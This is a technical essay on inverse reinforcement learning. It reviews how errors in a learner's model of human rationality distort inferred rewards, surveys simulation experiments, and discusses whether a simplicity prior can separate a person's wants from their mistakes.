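Most of the apparent conflict comes from the size of the rewards. Both of Hong and colleagues' corollaries include *R*ₘₐₓ, so the bounds are infinite if rewards can be arbitrarily large, as Skalse and Abate allow. Hong and colleagues fix the range of possible rewards and then ask what happens as the gap shrinks, whereas in Theorem 4 the gap is fixed first and the rewards are then chosen to be large enough for it to matter.

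The two papers also allow the learner different answers. With a single best fit, Hong and colleagues' learner could never infer that someone loves handing over money and hates getting it back. Skalse and Abate require every reward function that fits to be close to the truth. A result in *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies groups of agents, helps to connect these positions. Take any reward function that explains the agents' behaviour given how the world really works. If the learner knows their policy exactly but is slightly wrong about the world, some reward function that fits its mistaken account is close to the original. The difference for each action is at most

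*γ* · sum over *s*′ of |*V*(*s*′) · (error in the probability of *s*′)|

where *V*(*s*′) is the value of being in situation *s*′. If *γ* is 0.9, no value exceeds 10 and two probabilities are each off by 0.01, the difference is at most 0.18. So a good answer exists among those that fit, although nothing in the behaviour tells the learner which one it is. This bound also grows with the size of the values.

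The measures of error also differ. In squared distance, mistaking −1 for 9 is a small error next to rewards of 900 and 1,000. At a discount rate of 0.90, the 900 and the 1,000 cancel, so the STARC distance compares only the −1 with the 9.

Hong and colleagues' bound averages over the data that one person with particular wants might produce. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that holds for every possible set of wants, and a single saver with a large enough deposit is a counterexample. The averaged bound is more useful for a learner that already knows roughly what is at stake, but the worst case is harder to dismiss when the learner has to discover what matters to people.

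### Can we rule out large potentials?

Assuming that no reward is very large can keep the squared error small, but it doesn't do the same for the STARC distance. If all of the saver's rewards are divided by 1,000, the trip is worth −0.001, the deposit −0.9 and the repayment 1, so no reward is larger than 1. The learner infers 0.009 for the trip. The squared error is now 0.0001, but the sign is still wrong and the STARC distance has not changed. That distance depends on how large the potentials are compared with the person's other wants, and a cap on the total allows those wants to shrink. A cap can also turn a harmless error into a harmful one. If a person is twice as consistent as the learner assumes, the inferred rewards should be twice the true ones, which is harmless unless the cap rules them out. Villin and colleagues have to assume that their learner's cap does not.

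We could instead exclude large potentials directly, which would be reasonable for some tasks. Skalse and Abate give the example of reward functions that reward only a single step, such as arriving at a destination. No two of these functions differ by potential shaping. But the discount rate hardly matters for such tasks anyway, since a traveller with one destination should take the quickest route whatever the discount rate, at least if no route is risky.

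Ruling out rewards that look like a large potential is much less reasonable as a general assumption about people, because it would exclude anyone who accepts a large cost now for a benefit of similar size later. This describes much of education and work as well as saving. The wants hidden by a small error in the discount rate are also not always trivial. If a career decision involves a million dollars a year from now, a gap of 0.01 in the discount rate comes to $10,000, which is enough to hide a real dislike of the job.

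For errors about the world, Skalse and Abate consider reward functions that depend only on the situation and the action, not on the outcome. This rules out the two strange reward functions for the bus. But they note that potential shaping and redistribution can still combine to give equivalent reward functions of this restricted kind. If an outcome has a potential of 1,000 and the learner is wrong about its probability by 0.01, the action's value is off by 9 at a discount rate of 0.90. Any such restriction also helps only if the person's true reward function satisfies it.

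More varied observations may help instead. Rawat and Rust report a proof that rewards inferred from environments that work differently enough will transfer to new environments, even if the learner has not fully identified those rewards. In the bank example, a learner could watch the person choose whether to deposit $1,800 and collect $2,000. At a discount rate of 0.91, this is worth $19 to them, $10 more than the smaller deposit. If twice the money is worth twice as much, and the trip is equally unpleasant either way, only a discount rate of 0.91 explains the difference, and the learner can correct its mistake. Without those assumptions, it could keep its rate of 0.90 and conclude that the person enjoys going to the bank even more when carrying a larger sum.

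## What do experiments with wrong human models show?

The example of a deposit large enough to hide how someone feels about going to the bank proves that a small error in a human model can do serious harm, but not that small errors usually do. Several research groups, mostly between 2019 and 2023, studied how much harm errors do by giving a learner a wrong human model and measuring how wrong its conclusions were.

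To measure the effect of a wrong human model, experimenters need to know what the person really wants. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that experimenters who infer volunteers' reward functions have to rely on their own assumptions about the volunteers' biases, and may never find out if those assumptions are wrong. Like most researchers in this area, Chan, Critch and Dragan therefore simulated people whose reward functions and biases they chose.

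### Does a better model lead to better values?

Hong and colleagues tested whether the inferred reward improves steadily as the human model does, as their theorem about log-concave models predicts. They began with gridworlds, simulated maps on which an agent moves from square to square. Each map had 32 squares, including lava, a goal worth 3 and a waypoint worth 1, and 30 percent of moves went in an unintended direction. The learner had to infer the goal's value, assuming that the agent was noisily rational, knew how often moves go wrong and weighted future rewards correctly.

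The simulated agents broke these assumptions to varying degrees. Some underestimated the chance of a slip and took a dangerous route to the goal, so a learner can mistake them for agents that want the goal more. Others undervalued the future and settled for the waypoint, as if the goal were worth less. As either bias grew, the weighted distance (average KL divergence) between agent and model increased, and so did the squared error in the goal's inferred value. The error grew less than proportionally to the distance, and small distances never came with large errors.

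The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The learner inferred the pad's position from 10,000 observations of a simulated pilot. Some pilots misjudged how strongly the engines push sideways, and others had not finished learning to fly.

To test with real biases, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing the game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human. They gave the learner a series of human models, each a mixture of the network and a near-perfect pilot. The error in the inferred position of the pad shrank as the network's share of the mixture grew.

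This is encouraging, but the test was easy. Increasing the network's share of the mixture moves the model directly towards the true policy, which is the network itself, so the error had to become small eventually. Psychologists can't improve a theory of human behaviour this directly, and may introduce one mistake while fixing another.

The gridworld learner also considered only values between 1 and 4 for the goal, so it could overrate or underrate the goal but never conclude that the agent wanted to avoid it or preferred the waypoint. Skalse and Abate's counterexamples depend on reversals of this kind, so the experiment doesn't bear on them. The experiment also didn't include people whose behavior changes over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* notes that several earlier attempts to model human errors assume a fixed policy. The half-trained pilots in Lunar Lander each stayed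 at one level of skill, unlike real beginners, who improve.

### How much harm does the usual assumption do?

Chan and colleagues compared two possible sources of error in reward learning, the person's biases and the learner's mistaken belief that the person is Boltzmann-rational. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including random noise, optimism, hyperbolic discounting and two forms of short-sightedness, in 20 small random environments. Three situations in each environment carried a reward, and each reward could take four values, giving 64 possible reward functions. The learner watched up to 30 actions and then assigned a probability to each reward function.

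They scored the learner by its *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward function. A learner that ignores the person and gives all 64 reward functions the same probability scores 4.16. A learner that becomes confident in a wrong reward function and gives the true one a probability of only one in a thousand scores 6.9, which is worse.

When the learner wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality with *β* = 10, it sometimes did so badly that it would have been better off ignoring the person. The biases themselves did much less damage. If the learner had the correct model, every kind of irrationality except one had some setting at which the agent revealed more about its wants than a perfectly rational agent would. (The exception was a bias that exaggerates losses and makes large amounts count for less than they should.)

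Bad planning can reveal a person's preferences better than good planning, because good planners with different preferences often act the same way. In a driving simulation by Chan and colleagues, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars in much the same way under all four preferences tested. A learner with the correct model of the driver had a log loss of 1.383, hardly better than the 1.386 from guessing. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, it would leave the road to overtake if it had a strong enough preference for speed, and the learner's log loss fell to 0.690.

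The same short-sightedness misleads a learner that doesn't allow for it. One gridworld had a reward near the agent at the bottom of the map and another further away at the top. An agent that planned no more than four steps ahead went to the bottom, because the top reward was beyond that range. A learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality inferred that the bottom reward could not be worth much less than the top one.

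Few people would call this model "slightly wrong", since it assumes that the agent plans far ahead when the agent ignores everything more than four steps away. In a test closer to the question, Chan and colleagues gave the learner the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. In many cases the learner still did much better than when it assumed Boltzmann rationality. It also did better when it confused the two forms of short-sightedness, steep discounting and a hard limit on how many steps ahead the agent looks.

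This result does not necessarily conflict with Skalse and Abate's theorem that no error in the discount rate is small enough to be safe. The theorem relies on large rewards that cancel at one discount rate but not at another, and such rewards are unlikely among 64 reward functions with modest rewards in three situations.

### Can a learner work out the biases for itself?

If assuming the wrong bias does so much harm, a learner might do better to infer the person's biases from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using 14-by-14 grids with rewards on seven squares. They simulated six demonstrators and a noisy version of each: one optimal, two with different forms of hyperbolic discounting, one short-sighted, one overconfident about where its moves would lead and one underconfident.

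The learner modeled the demonstrator's planner with a neural network. In one version, it trained the network on 7,000 examples with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. Another version had no known rewards, so it started with a network that imitated an optimal agent and adjusted the network and the rewards together. For comparison, the researchers trained networks to imitate only optimal or only Boltzmann-rational agents. They also tried an exact planning calculation that assumed a near-optimal demonstrator.

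They measured success by how much of the maximum possible reward a machine would collect if it pursued the inferred rewards with a perfect planner. Averaged over each group of six demonstrators, the results were:

| Model of the demonstrator | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation, near-optimal | 96% | 48% |
| Network, optimal | 87% | 47% |
| Network, Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% |
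| Network, learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network, learned without known rewards | 87% | 86% |

Shah and colleagues concluded that the inaccuracy of neural networks as planners "dwarfed" the benefit of learning the biases. For an optimal demonstrator, the exact calculation recovered 98.1 percent of the reward, while the network that learned from known rewards recovered 86.9 percent. Even when its model of the demonstrator was slightly wrong, the exact calculation recovered at least 96 percent from both hyperbolic discounters.

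The conclusion doesn't hold for noisy demonstrators. The exact calculation recovered only 8.7 percent from an agent that was rational apart from Boltzmann noise, while the network that learned from known rewards recovered 91.4 percent. That network also did better over all twelve demonstrators, with 89.5 percent against 71.9 percent for the exact calculation. So the exact model was an excellent approximation of a hyperbolic discounter but a terrible one of someone who makes random mistakes.

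Hyperbolic discounting did so little harm partly because of how success was measured. Shah and colleagues suggest that a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square reveals its location, even by a poor route, and a machine that knows the location can go there and stay. It needs to know very little about the other squares. A STARC distance would penalize errors about those squares more heavily, because it depends on how the inferred rewards rank every policy.

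### What if the learner is wrong about the options?

A learner may correctly model how a person chooses but be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts after overlooking a cheaper, larger one because of its dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

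The researchers tested such errors in four gridworlds with lava and a goal worth 2. The learner had to infer how the simulated person felt about lava and about each extra step. The person picked the best path from one list, but the learner assumed the person was choosing from a different list. The researchers measured regret against a learner that knew the right list. This regret can be negative, because even a learner with the right list may draw a poor conclusion from one path, and assuming the wrong list can happen to correct it.

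| Could the person choose the best path on either list? | Error in the learner's list | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds some false options | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds some false options | 0.228 |
| No | Does both | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the error often made no difference to what the machine did. Freedman and colleagues also prove that if the person would choose the same path from either list, swapping the lists turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one. Errors in the two directions then cancel on average.

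In the bottom row, by contrast, the average regret is about what the goal is worth, and the worst case reached 24.7. Suppose a person can choose only between two long paths through lava and takes the slightly less bad one. The learner's list of options leaves out the worse path but includes several short, safe ones that the person could not take. The person therefore seems to have chosen the worst path available, and the learner infers that they like lava and long journeys.

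The number of options the learner gets wrong poorly predicts the regret. In a fifth gridworld, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, as people might if they take "goal" to mean the end of the task. The learner's list contained one extra path, which avoided the lava but never reached the goal. This error produced a regret of 0.666.

Missing information can have a similar effect. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) considers records, such as those in healthcare, that lack something the decision-maker could see at the time. A sensible decision may then look like a mistake, and the learner may infer misleading rewards. The paper's method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal. The size of that change is in effect a distance between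 the record and a rational explanation of it, but we cannot tell from a small distance whether the expert saw something extra or made a mistake.

### Assuming too much rationality

In theory, a wrong noise level *β* can be harmless, but only if the learner has the person's complete policy and can infer rewards of any size. When the learner sees only a few choices, the noise level determines how much weight each choice gets.

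In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues studied this in gridworlds where a square's colour determined its reward. The learner chose among 1,000 reward functions after five pieces of feedback. It either assumed that *β* was 1 or estimated *β* beforehand from tasks with known rewards. Overestimating *β* did much more harm than underestimating it.

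A choice between two options shows why. Suppose someone mistakenly picks an option that is worth 1 less to them than the other. Under *β* = 1, someone with the opposite preference would be 2.7 times as likely to make that choice, so a few good choices can outweigh the mistake. Under *β* = 10, they would be 22,000 times as likely to make it, and the learner almost rules out the person's true preference. Assuming too low a *β* does less harm. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward function fits their choices at least as well as any other, whatever *β* the learner assumes, and a low *β* only makes the learner more cautious.

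Estimating *β* also helped with some simulated biases that no value of *β* describes correctly. It reduced regret for agents who undervalued the future and for agents who cared mostly about the most intense moment of an experience, though regret often stayed higher than for a learner with the correct model of the bias. It did not help with optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes, partly because the best-fitting *β* for an optimist changes with what the optimist wants, so an estimate from one task works poorly in another.

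Ghosal and colleagues repeated the test with seven volunteers, who did a hard task, steering on a slippery map, and an easy one, comparing pairs of paths. Estimating *β* helped the learner interpret the steering but made little difference for the comparisons.

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) tests much larger errors. Its method infers one reward function from four types of simulated feedback: comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and signals to stop. In one test, the learner assumed a *β* of 10 for demonstrations when the true value was 0.1, and a *β* of 5 for comparisons when the true value was 0.01. If one option is better by 1, someone with *β* = 0.01 picks it 50.2 percent of the time, but the learner's model predicts 99.3 percent.

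On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is near-optimal, the score of a learner that relied only on demonstrations fell from 95 to 10 in one gridworld. A learner that used all four types of feedback still scored at least 90 in all three gridworlds when the comparisons, ratings or stop signals were unreliable, but unreliable demonstrations cut its score to 38, 50 and 73. Each figure is an average of only ten runs, with standard errors of up to 17 points.

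Other feedback can evidently make up for a badly wrong model of one feedback type, at least if that type isn't demonstrations. But these results don't isolate the harm done by the wrong model. Someone with *β* = 0.01 chooses almost at random, so their comparisons would give a learner very little information even if it knew the correct noise level. Baur and colleagues compare their results only with those from much more reliable feedback.

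### Which kind of closeness predicted the right values?

Accuracy at predicting behaviour is the easiest measure to obtain, but in Shah and colleagues' experiments it did not indicate how good the inferred rewards were. They moved the walls of their gridworlds and tested how well each learner predicted the demonstrator's next action. For an optimal demonstrator, the best predictor was a network that had learned the planner and the rewards together without starting from an optimal agent. It predicted 72.4 percent of actions correctly, but the rewards it inferred scored only 2.6 percent of the maximum. The exact calculation predicted 25.7 percent of actions and recovered 98.1 percent of the reward.

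Several actions are often equally good in a gridworld, so even a correct model can score badly on such a test. These ties don't explain why the best predictor was so wrong about the rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem explains that error, because a learner that can adjust both the planner and the rewards can fit the behaviour with almost any rewards.

A much better fit can also leave the inferred values unchanged. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded 52 people crossing a simulated road and used recordings of 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Standard methods assume that people plan indefinitely far ahead. A model with limited foresight that varied with the situation raised the share of actions predicted correctly from 54.9 to 64.7 percent on the road and from 62.9 to 71.8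 percent on the highway. The reward function inferred with this model was consistent with the one inferred under the standard assumption.

This does not show that the inferred rewards are robust to errors in the human model. The method first learns the rewards using a fixed mixture of planning depths, and only then estimates how far ahead people look in each situation, so any accuracy gained in the second step could not have changed the rewards. We also do not know what the players wanted beyond the game's score, so both models could be wrong in the same way.

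KL divergence can fail too when measured at the best-fitting reward function. Ghosal and colleagues simulated an agent with a discount rate of 0.1, which hardly looks beyond the next step. The Boltzmann model could match this agent's behaviour almost perfectly, but it did so about equally well with every reward function they sampled. Its inferences were worse than those of a learner that accounted for the agent's short-sightedness. A small divergence between the model and the person is therefore useful only if it is small compared with the divergences between people with different reward functions.

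In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the weighted distance did better than these measures and better than the size of the mistake about the world. In one of their three gridworlds, the error in the goal's value rose faster than in the others as the agent became more overconfident about its moves. The weighted distance also rose faster there, so it was the better indicator of that error. No study has compared all of these measures on the same tasks, and this comparison covers only one kind of bias.

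The choice of measure for the error in values also matters. Baur and colleagues report EPIC distances between inferred and true rewards for learners whose models of the feedback were correct. In one gridworld, a learner with all four types of feedback and a learner with only two had almost identical distances of 0.520 and 0.522, but machines that pursued the two inferred rewards scored 95 and 64.

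Calculating the weighted distance requires already knowing what the person wants. Ghosal and colleagues assign their volunteers a reward function and assume that the volunteers adopt it as their goal. Their result applies elsewhere only if people also make the same kinds of mistakes when they pursue their own goals. Shah and colleagues make a similar assumption when they learn a planner from tasks with known rewards. They doubt that it holds for very different tasks, because people may use different rules of thumb for each.

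## Does a preference for simple explanations pick out the right model?

A learner that can adjust both the planner and the rewards may predict behaviour well and still get the wants wrong, as one of the networks in Shah and colleagues' gridworlds did. When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. A value learner could likewise choose the simplest decomposition that fits Alice's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann note that theorems like theirs usually stop being an obstacle once simple hypotheses get more credence, but they argue that theirs remains one. They prove that some absurd decompositions are almost as simple as any that fit, then argue informally that the sensible ones are more complicated. Most of the dispute has been about the informal argument.

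### What counts as simple

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object, *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. For example, if someone alternates between tea and coffee for 10,000 mornings, a one-line program can print the whole record of what they drank. If they instead choose by tossing a coin each morning, almost certainly no program much shorter than 10,000 bits can print the record.

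A *simplicity prior* gives more initial credence to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. The best-known one is the Solomonoff prior, which *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) defines as

*ξ* = sum over *ν* of 2^(−*K*(*ν*)) · *ν*

Each hypothesis *ν* assigns probabilities to data, and the sum covers, roughly, every hypothesis that a program can approximate. Each extra bit of complexity halves a hypothesis's weight.

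Now give a learner Alice's complete policy. The evidence cannot favour one decomposition that fits over another, so the odds between them depend on complexity alone:

credence in (*p*₁, *R*₁) / credence in (*p*₂, *R*₂) = 2^(*K*(*p*₂, *R*₂) − *K*(*p*₁, *R*₁))

A decomposition that is ten bits shorter gets about a thousand times the credence.

Simpler hypotheses may not deserve this advantage. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) finds no serious foundation for believing they are more likely to be true. It attributes the case for simplicity in machine learning to practical concerns, such as the amount of computation required and the accuracy of predictions outside the training data. Predictive accuracy can't help us choose between decompositions of the same complete policy, because they all make the same predictions.

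### Absurd explanations that are nearly the simplest

Three degenerate decompositions fit any policy *π*: an indifferent planner with a reward of zero, a greedy planner with a reward for doing exactly what *π* does, and the negation of that greedy pair. Armstrong and Mindermann show how to build each of them from any other pair (*p*, *R*) that fits:

1. Apply *p* to *R*, which gives *π*.
2. Write either a planner that returns *π* whatever the reward, or a reward function that gives 1 for following *π* and 0 for anything else.
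3. Add the missing half, which is either a reward of zero or the greedy planner. In most programming languages the greedy planner is a short loop that looks for the highest reward.
4. To get the anti-greedy pair, negate both halves of the greedy one.

Each recipe is a few lines of code. The recipe that turns any pair (*p*, *R*) into (−*p*, −*R*) is a fourth. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language *c-reasonable* if none of the four adds more than *c* bits to the complexity of any pair. What makes a language reasonable in general is an open problem, and they settle for a *c* that seems intuitively low.

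Their Proposition 7 states that in a *c*-reasonable language, all three degenerate pairs are within *c* bits of the simplest pair that fits. They prove this by applying each recipe to the simplest pair, which produces a degenerate pair at most *c* bits longer.

This doesn't show that a degenerate pair is the simplest. A small difference in bits can also be a large difference in credence. If *c* is 20, the simplest pair could have a million times the credence of each degenerate one, and the proposition doesn't rule out that the simplest pair is a sensible account of Alice.

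Proposition 8 is more damaging. It states that, for any pair (*p*, *R*), the lengths of (*p*, *R*) and (−*p*, −*R*) differ by at most *c* bits, because negating either pair gives the other. If the two minus signs added five bits and these were the only candidates, a learner would be 97 percent confident that Alice wants to finish her paper and 3 percent confident that she wants not to finish and is bad at avoiding it. This preference could even reverse, since the sensible version may be the one that needs the minus sign in a program that stores penalties instead of rewards.

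The measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) has the same symmetry. It scores how goal-directed a system is by how well we can predict its behaviour if we assume that it optimises some utility function. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores highly, but a system that reliably gets the worst result can score as highly as one that gets the best.

### Charging for running time

The greedy decomposition is short but looks wasteful. To find the best of ten actions, the greedy planner has to consult the reward function ten times, and each time the reward function runs *π*. A prior that penalised slow programs might therefore exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures in an appendix:

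*Kt* = length of planner + length of reward function + log(running time)

*KT* = length of planner + length of reward function + running time

Running ten times as long adds only about 3.3 bits to *Kt* if the logarithm is to base 2. It adds far more to *KT*. If *π* takes a million steps, the greedy pair needs about nine million extra steps. But neither penalty applies to the indifferent planner, because it runs *π* once and doesn't use the reward.

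The greedy planner can avoid them too if it can read the reward function's source code. Before searching, it checks whether the code has the form "run *π* and give 1 if the action matches". If so, it runs *π* once and returns the answer. Otherwise it searches as usual. It makes the same choices as before for every reward function, but on this one it takes barely longer than *π* itself. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude in Proposition 10, whose proof they only sketch, that the degenerate pairs remain close to the simplest under both measures.

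Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help, since each degenerate pair has one half that is as simple as possible. Some people have proposed requiring the two halves to be about equally complex. That would exclude all three pairs but not mixtures of them, such as a model in which Alice is indifferent to everything on some days and wants to do exactly what she does on the others.

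### Is the sensible explanation more complicated?

Occam's razor misleads the learner only if the reasonable decomposition is noticeably longer than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, but they don't prove it, because a proof would need a formal definition of "reasonable", and that definition would probably solve the whole problem. They call a decomposition reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about rationality.

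Such a pair has to fix the size of every bias. For anchoring, it must imply how strongly an irrelevant number affects this person's offers, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. We can calculate the person's regret in each situation from any planner and reward function. The results form an enormous, irregular table for a reasonable pair, but a trivial one for the degenerate pairs. Alice's regret is 0 at every step under two of the degenerate pairs and exactly 1 at every step under the anti-greedy one.

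People also disagree about what belongs in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Tversky on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A decomposition of Alice's behaviour would therefore reflect the person who made it as well as Alice. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method of inferring wants from behaviour without finding one.

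### Would the same argument defeat physics?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher best known for forecasting AI progress, objected that if this reasoning shows that Occam's razor fails for wants, it also shows that it fails for physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe, *E*, by laws *L* acting on initial conditions *C*, so that *L*(*C*) = *E*. In a degenerate version of this split, the initial conditions could be empty and the law could be "*E* happens", or the initial conditions could be *E* and the law could do nothing. Both versions are nearly as short as the shortest explanation, because each can use that explanation to specify *E*. The true laws and conditions are complicated, they carry information that *E* lacks (such as what would have happened under different conditions), and physicists have not finished finding them. Few philosophers of science would reject Occam's razor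 in physics on these grounds.

Kokotajlo also stated the possibility that Armstrong and Mindermann need to exclude, the *Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, the intended decomposition is the simplest way to generate the policy. Suppose the shortest program that produces Alice's behaviour contains a reward function *R* and a planner *p* that acts on it. The shortest way to write the policy *π* is then as *p*(*R*), and each degenerate pair has to include *π*. The degenerate pairs would therefore be the intended pair plus some extra code, and a learner that tried the shortest candidates first would find the intended pair first. The complexity of human bias doesn't count against the hypothesis, because the policy already contains all the effects of that bias.

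This hypothesis is not absurd, because a goal sometimes does shorten a description. *Agents and Devices* (2018) compares a stone, a thermostat and AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A falling stone's path is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a desire to reach the ground, which would not explain the shape of the path. For the thermostat, the rule "if it is cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. But that phrase predicts good moves in general, not the network's particular mistakes, and a decomposition of a person has to reproduce every mistake exactly.

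Armstrong replied that physicists are trying to predict what happens, including in experiments that nobody has run, and that this corresponds to finding a person's policy. With unlimited data and perfect reasoning, physicists would be finished, but a value learner would still have to split the policy into wants and mistakes. Kokotajlo answered that physicists need their split too, for questions about what would have happened. One such question is whether posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have led to a launch. If the law is simply "*E* happens", posting them would have changed nothing.

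Rohin Shah, who led the gridworld experiments on learning people's biases, accepted part of this, agreeing that laws chosen only for brevity and accuracy would probably fail on such questions. Shah thinks that if the method does work in physics, it works because the world really runs on simple dynamics that are the same for every state. But Shah would be astonished if people had a reward function in their heads that drove what they do.

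Another participant pointed out that the laws of physics act on a new state at every moment, so the history of the universe contains countless examples of what they do with different inputs, whereas a person's behaviour shows what their planner does with only one reward function. This looks like the most important difference between the two cases. A short description of the universe has to capture how the laws work in general, but a short description of Alice does not have to include a planner that would work with other reward functions.

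Physicists can also use a refinement of Occam's razor that is hard to apply to value learning. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*, Vanessa Kosoy's research agenda for a mathematical theory of agents, describes a measure called *sophistication*. The sophistication of some data is the length of the shortest program that halts on every input and produces the data from some input, where the program and that input have a combined length within *c* bits of the shortest possible. The program captures the regularities in the data, and the input contains the random details. But a person's systematic biases are regularities just as much as their wants are, so Alice's wish to finish and her habit of delay would both go into the program, leaving only her random slips in the input.

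Kokotajlo's analogy shows a gap in the informal argument. Complexity, extra information and a long unsuccessful search do not rule out that the intended explanation is the shortest. But the analogy does not show that Occam's razor works as well for identifying what people want as it does for physics.

### How much does it cost to list the biases?

Armstrong's main defence was that a reasonable pair determines both the policy and the table of biases, so its shortest description must be at least about as long as the shortest description of the two together. Armstrong compared this to compressed files. A file that unpacks into a picture and a large, unrelated second picture has to be bigger than a file that unpacks into the first picture alone.

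Kokotajlo objected that calling the second picture unrelated assumes the conclusion. The reply is fair, and a standard identity shows exactly where the two disagree:

*K*(policy and biases) ≈ *K*(policy) + *K*(biases, given the shortest program for the policy)

Armstrong thinks the last term is large. Under the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis it is close to zero, because the shortest program already contains the planner and the reward function, and the biases follow from those. Armstrong granted that there might be a simple route from policy to biases, but said that the claim needs support and that the failure to find such a route so far is evidence against it.

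That evidence is weak, because a rule can be short without being usable. "Find the shortest program that produces this behaviour, and split it into planner and reward" takes one line. If the program is a billion bits long, stating its length adds only a few dozen bits to the rule, and a computer given that length could in principle find the program by brute force. The search would be hopeless in practice, so centuries of failure are little evidence about whether the rule would work.

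Disagreement between people is better evidence for Armstrong's view. If two cultures divide the same behaviour into wants and mistakes differently, at most one of them can match the division in the shortest program, and specifying whose judgement to follow takes extra bits.

Someone would also have to recognise the reward function inside the program. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a very strong hand who calls a bet. She may want to win money, or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and here the two goals are exact opposites. One possible program for her decisions estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. Another estimates it from her opponent's confident manner and calls if it is below a half. The programs seem to show what she wants, but only if variables with names like "chance of winning" really mean that,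 and nothing in a brain is labelled this way.

### How many rivals are there?

Armstrong's main worry is the pairs that are almost as bad as the three degenerate ones. Two bits of information are enough to exclude those three, but excluding the others would take more. Armstrong argued that by the time we had excluded them all, we would have specified the right pair by hand.

Shah made a related argument by counting. Suppose a very large number *N* of decompositions have about the same complexity as the correct one. If the correct one is no more likely than the others to be the shortest, the chance that it is the shortest is 1/*N*, or practically zero. Kokotajlo replied that theories of similar complexity can still differ in length. Adding a pointless twist to any theory produces a slightly longer rival, and Occam's razor rules out all such rivals at once.

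A preference for simpler explanations works against rivals made by adding a twist to the truth, but not against rivals that are simpler than the truth. Kokotajlo gave the example of someone who says they care about the poor, but gives little, conspicuously, and to ineffective charities. Perhaps they do care, and several separate weaknesses explain their giving. Or perhaps they want other people, and themselves, to believe that they care. Both accounts fit the behavior equally well, but the cynical one is much shorter. Kokotajlo was inclined to think that we do reason this way and that the cynical conclusion may be right. But the same reasoning counts against anyone whose good intentions are frustrated by several unrelated failings. Shah's 1/*N* at least doesn't require assuming that the simpler account of a person is true.

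Kokotajlo suspected that the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is false. One reason is that the shortest description of a person might not mention wants or mistakes. Intelligent beings could eventually evolve in a universe with simple laws, simulate our universe and write out that person's complete policy. The shortest description of the person might then be a program that runs the simple universe until the writing appears and reads it. A penalty for running time could exclude this program, and Kokotajlo thought a prior with such a penalty more suitable for finite minds, though Shah did not find it much better. A more ordinary reason is that the best theory of the brain will probably have many parts, none of them labelled "planner" or "reward function". People would then have to argue about which parts an AI should respect and which it should improve on.

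### Goals that are simple to state and hard to achieve

Other researchers have tried to build simplicity into the definition of what an agent wants. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015) uses Bayes' theorem to attribute preferences to physical objects, with a Solomonoff prior over utility functions. It acknowledges that the result can't be computed, and that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate it.

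Kosoy's proposal deals with trivial preferences directly, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* presents it as an answer to Armstrong and Mindermann. For a policy *π*, it gives each candidate utility function *U* the score

*K*(simplest policy that does at least as well as *π* by *U*) − *K*(*U*)

and attributes to the agent the *U* with the highest score. How well a policy does is an average over possible environments, weighted by the Solomonoff prior. A good explanation of behaviour is thus a goal that is simple to state but hard to achieve as well as the agent does.

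Suppose *U* takes 1,000 bits to state, and the shortest program that does as well by *U* as the agent is 50,000 bits long. Then *U* scores 49,000. A utility function that rewards doing exactly what *π* does is about as complex as *π*, so it scores about zero at best. A utility function that is always zero also scores about zero, because every policy does equally well by it.

The opposite of *U* fails as well. An agent that is good at achieving *U* is terrible at achieving −*U*, so a trivial program could do better, and the score is negative. Proposition 8 showed that simplicity alone cannot separate a reward function from its opposite. Kosoy's score separates them because it is also based on the assumption that agents tend to be good at getting what they want, and it excludes planners that work against their own goals. This normative assumption is plausible, but it means the proposal supplements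 Occam's razor rather than refuting Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

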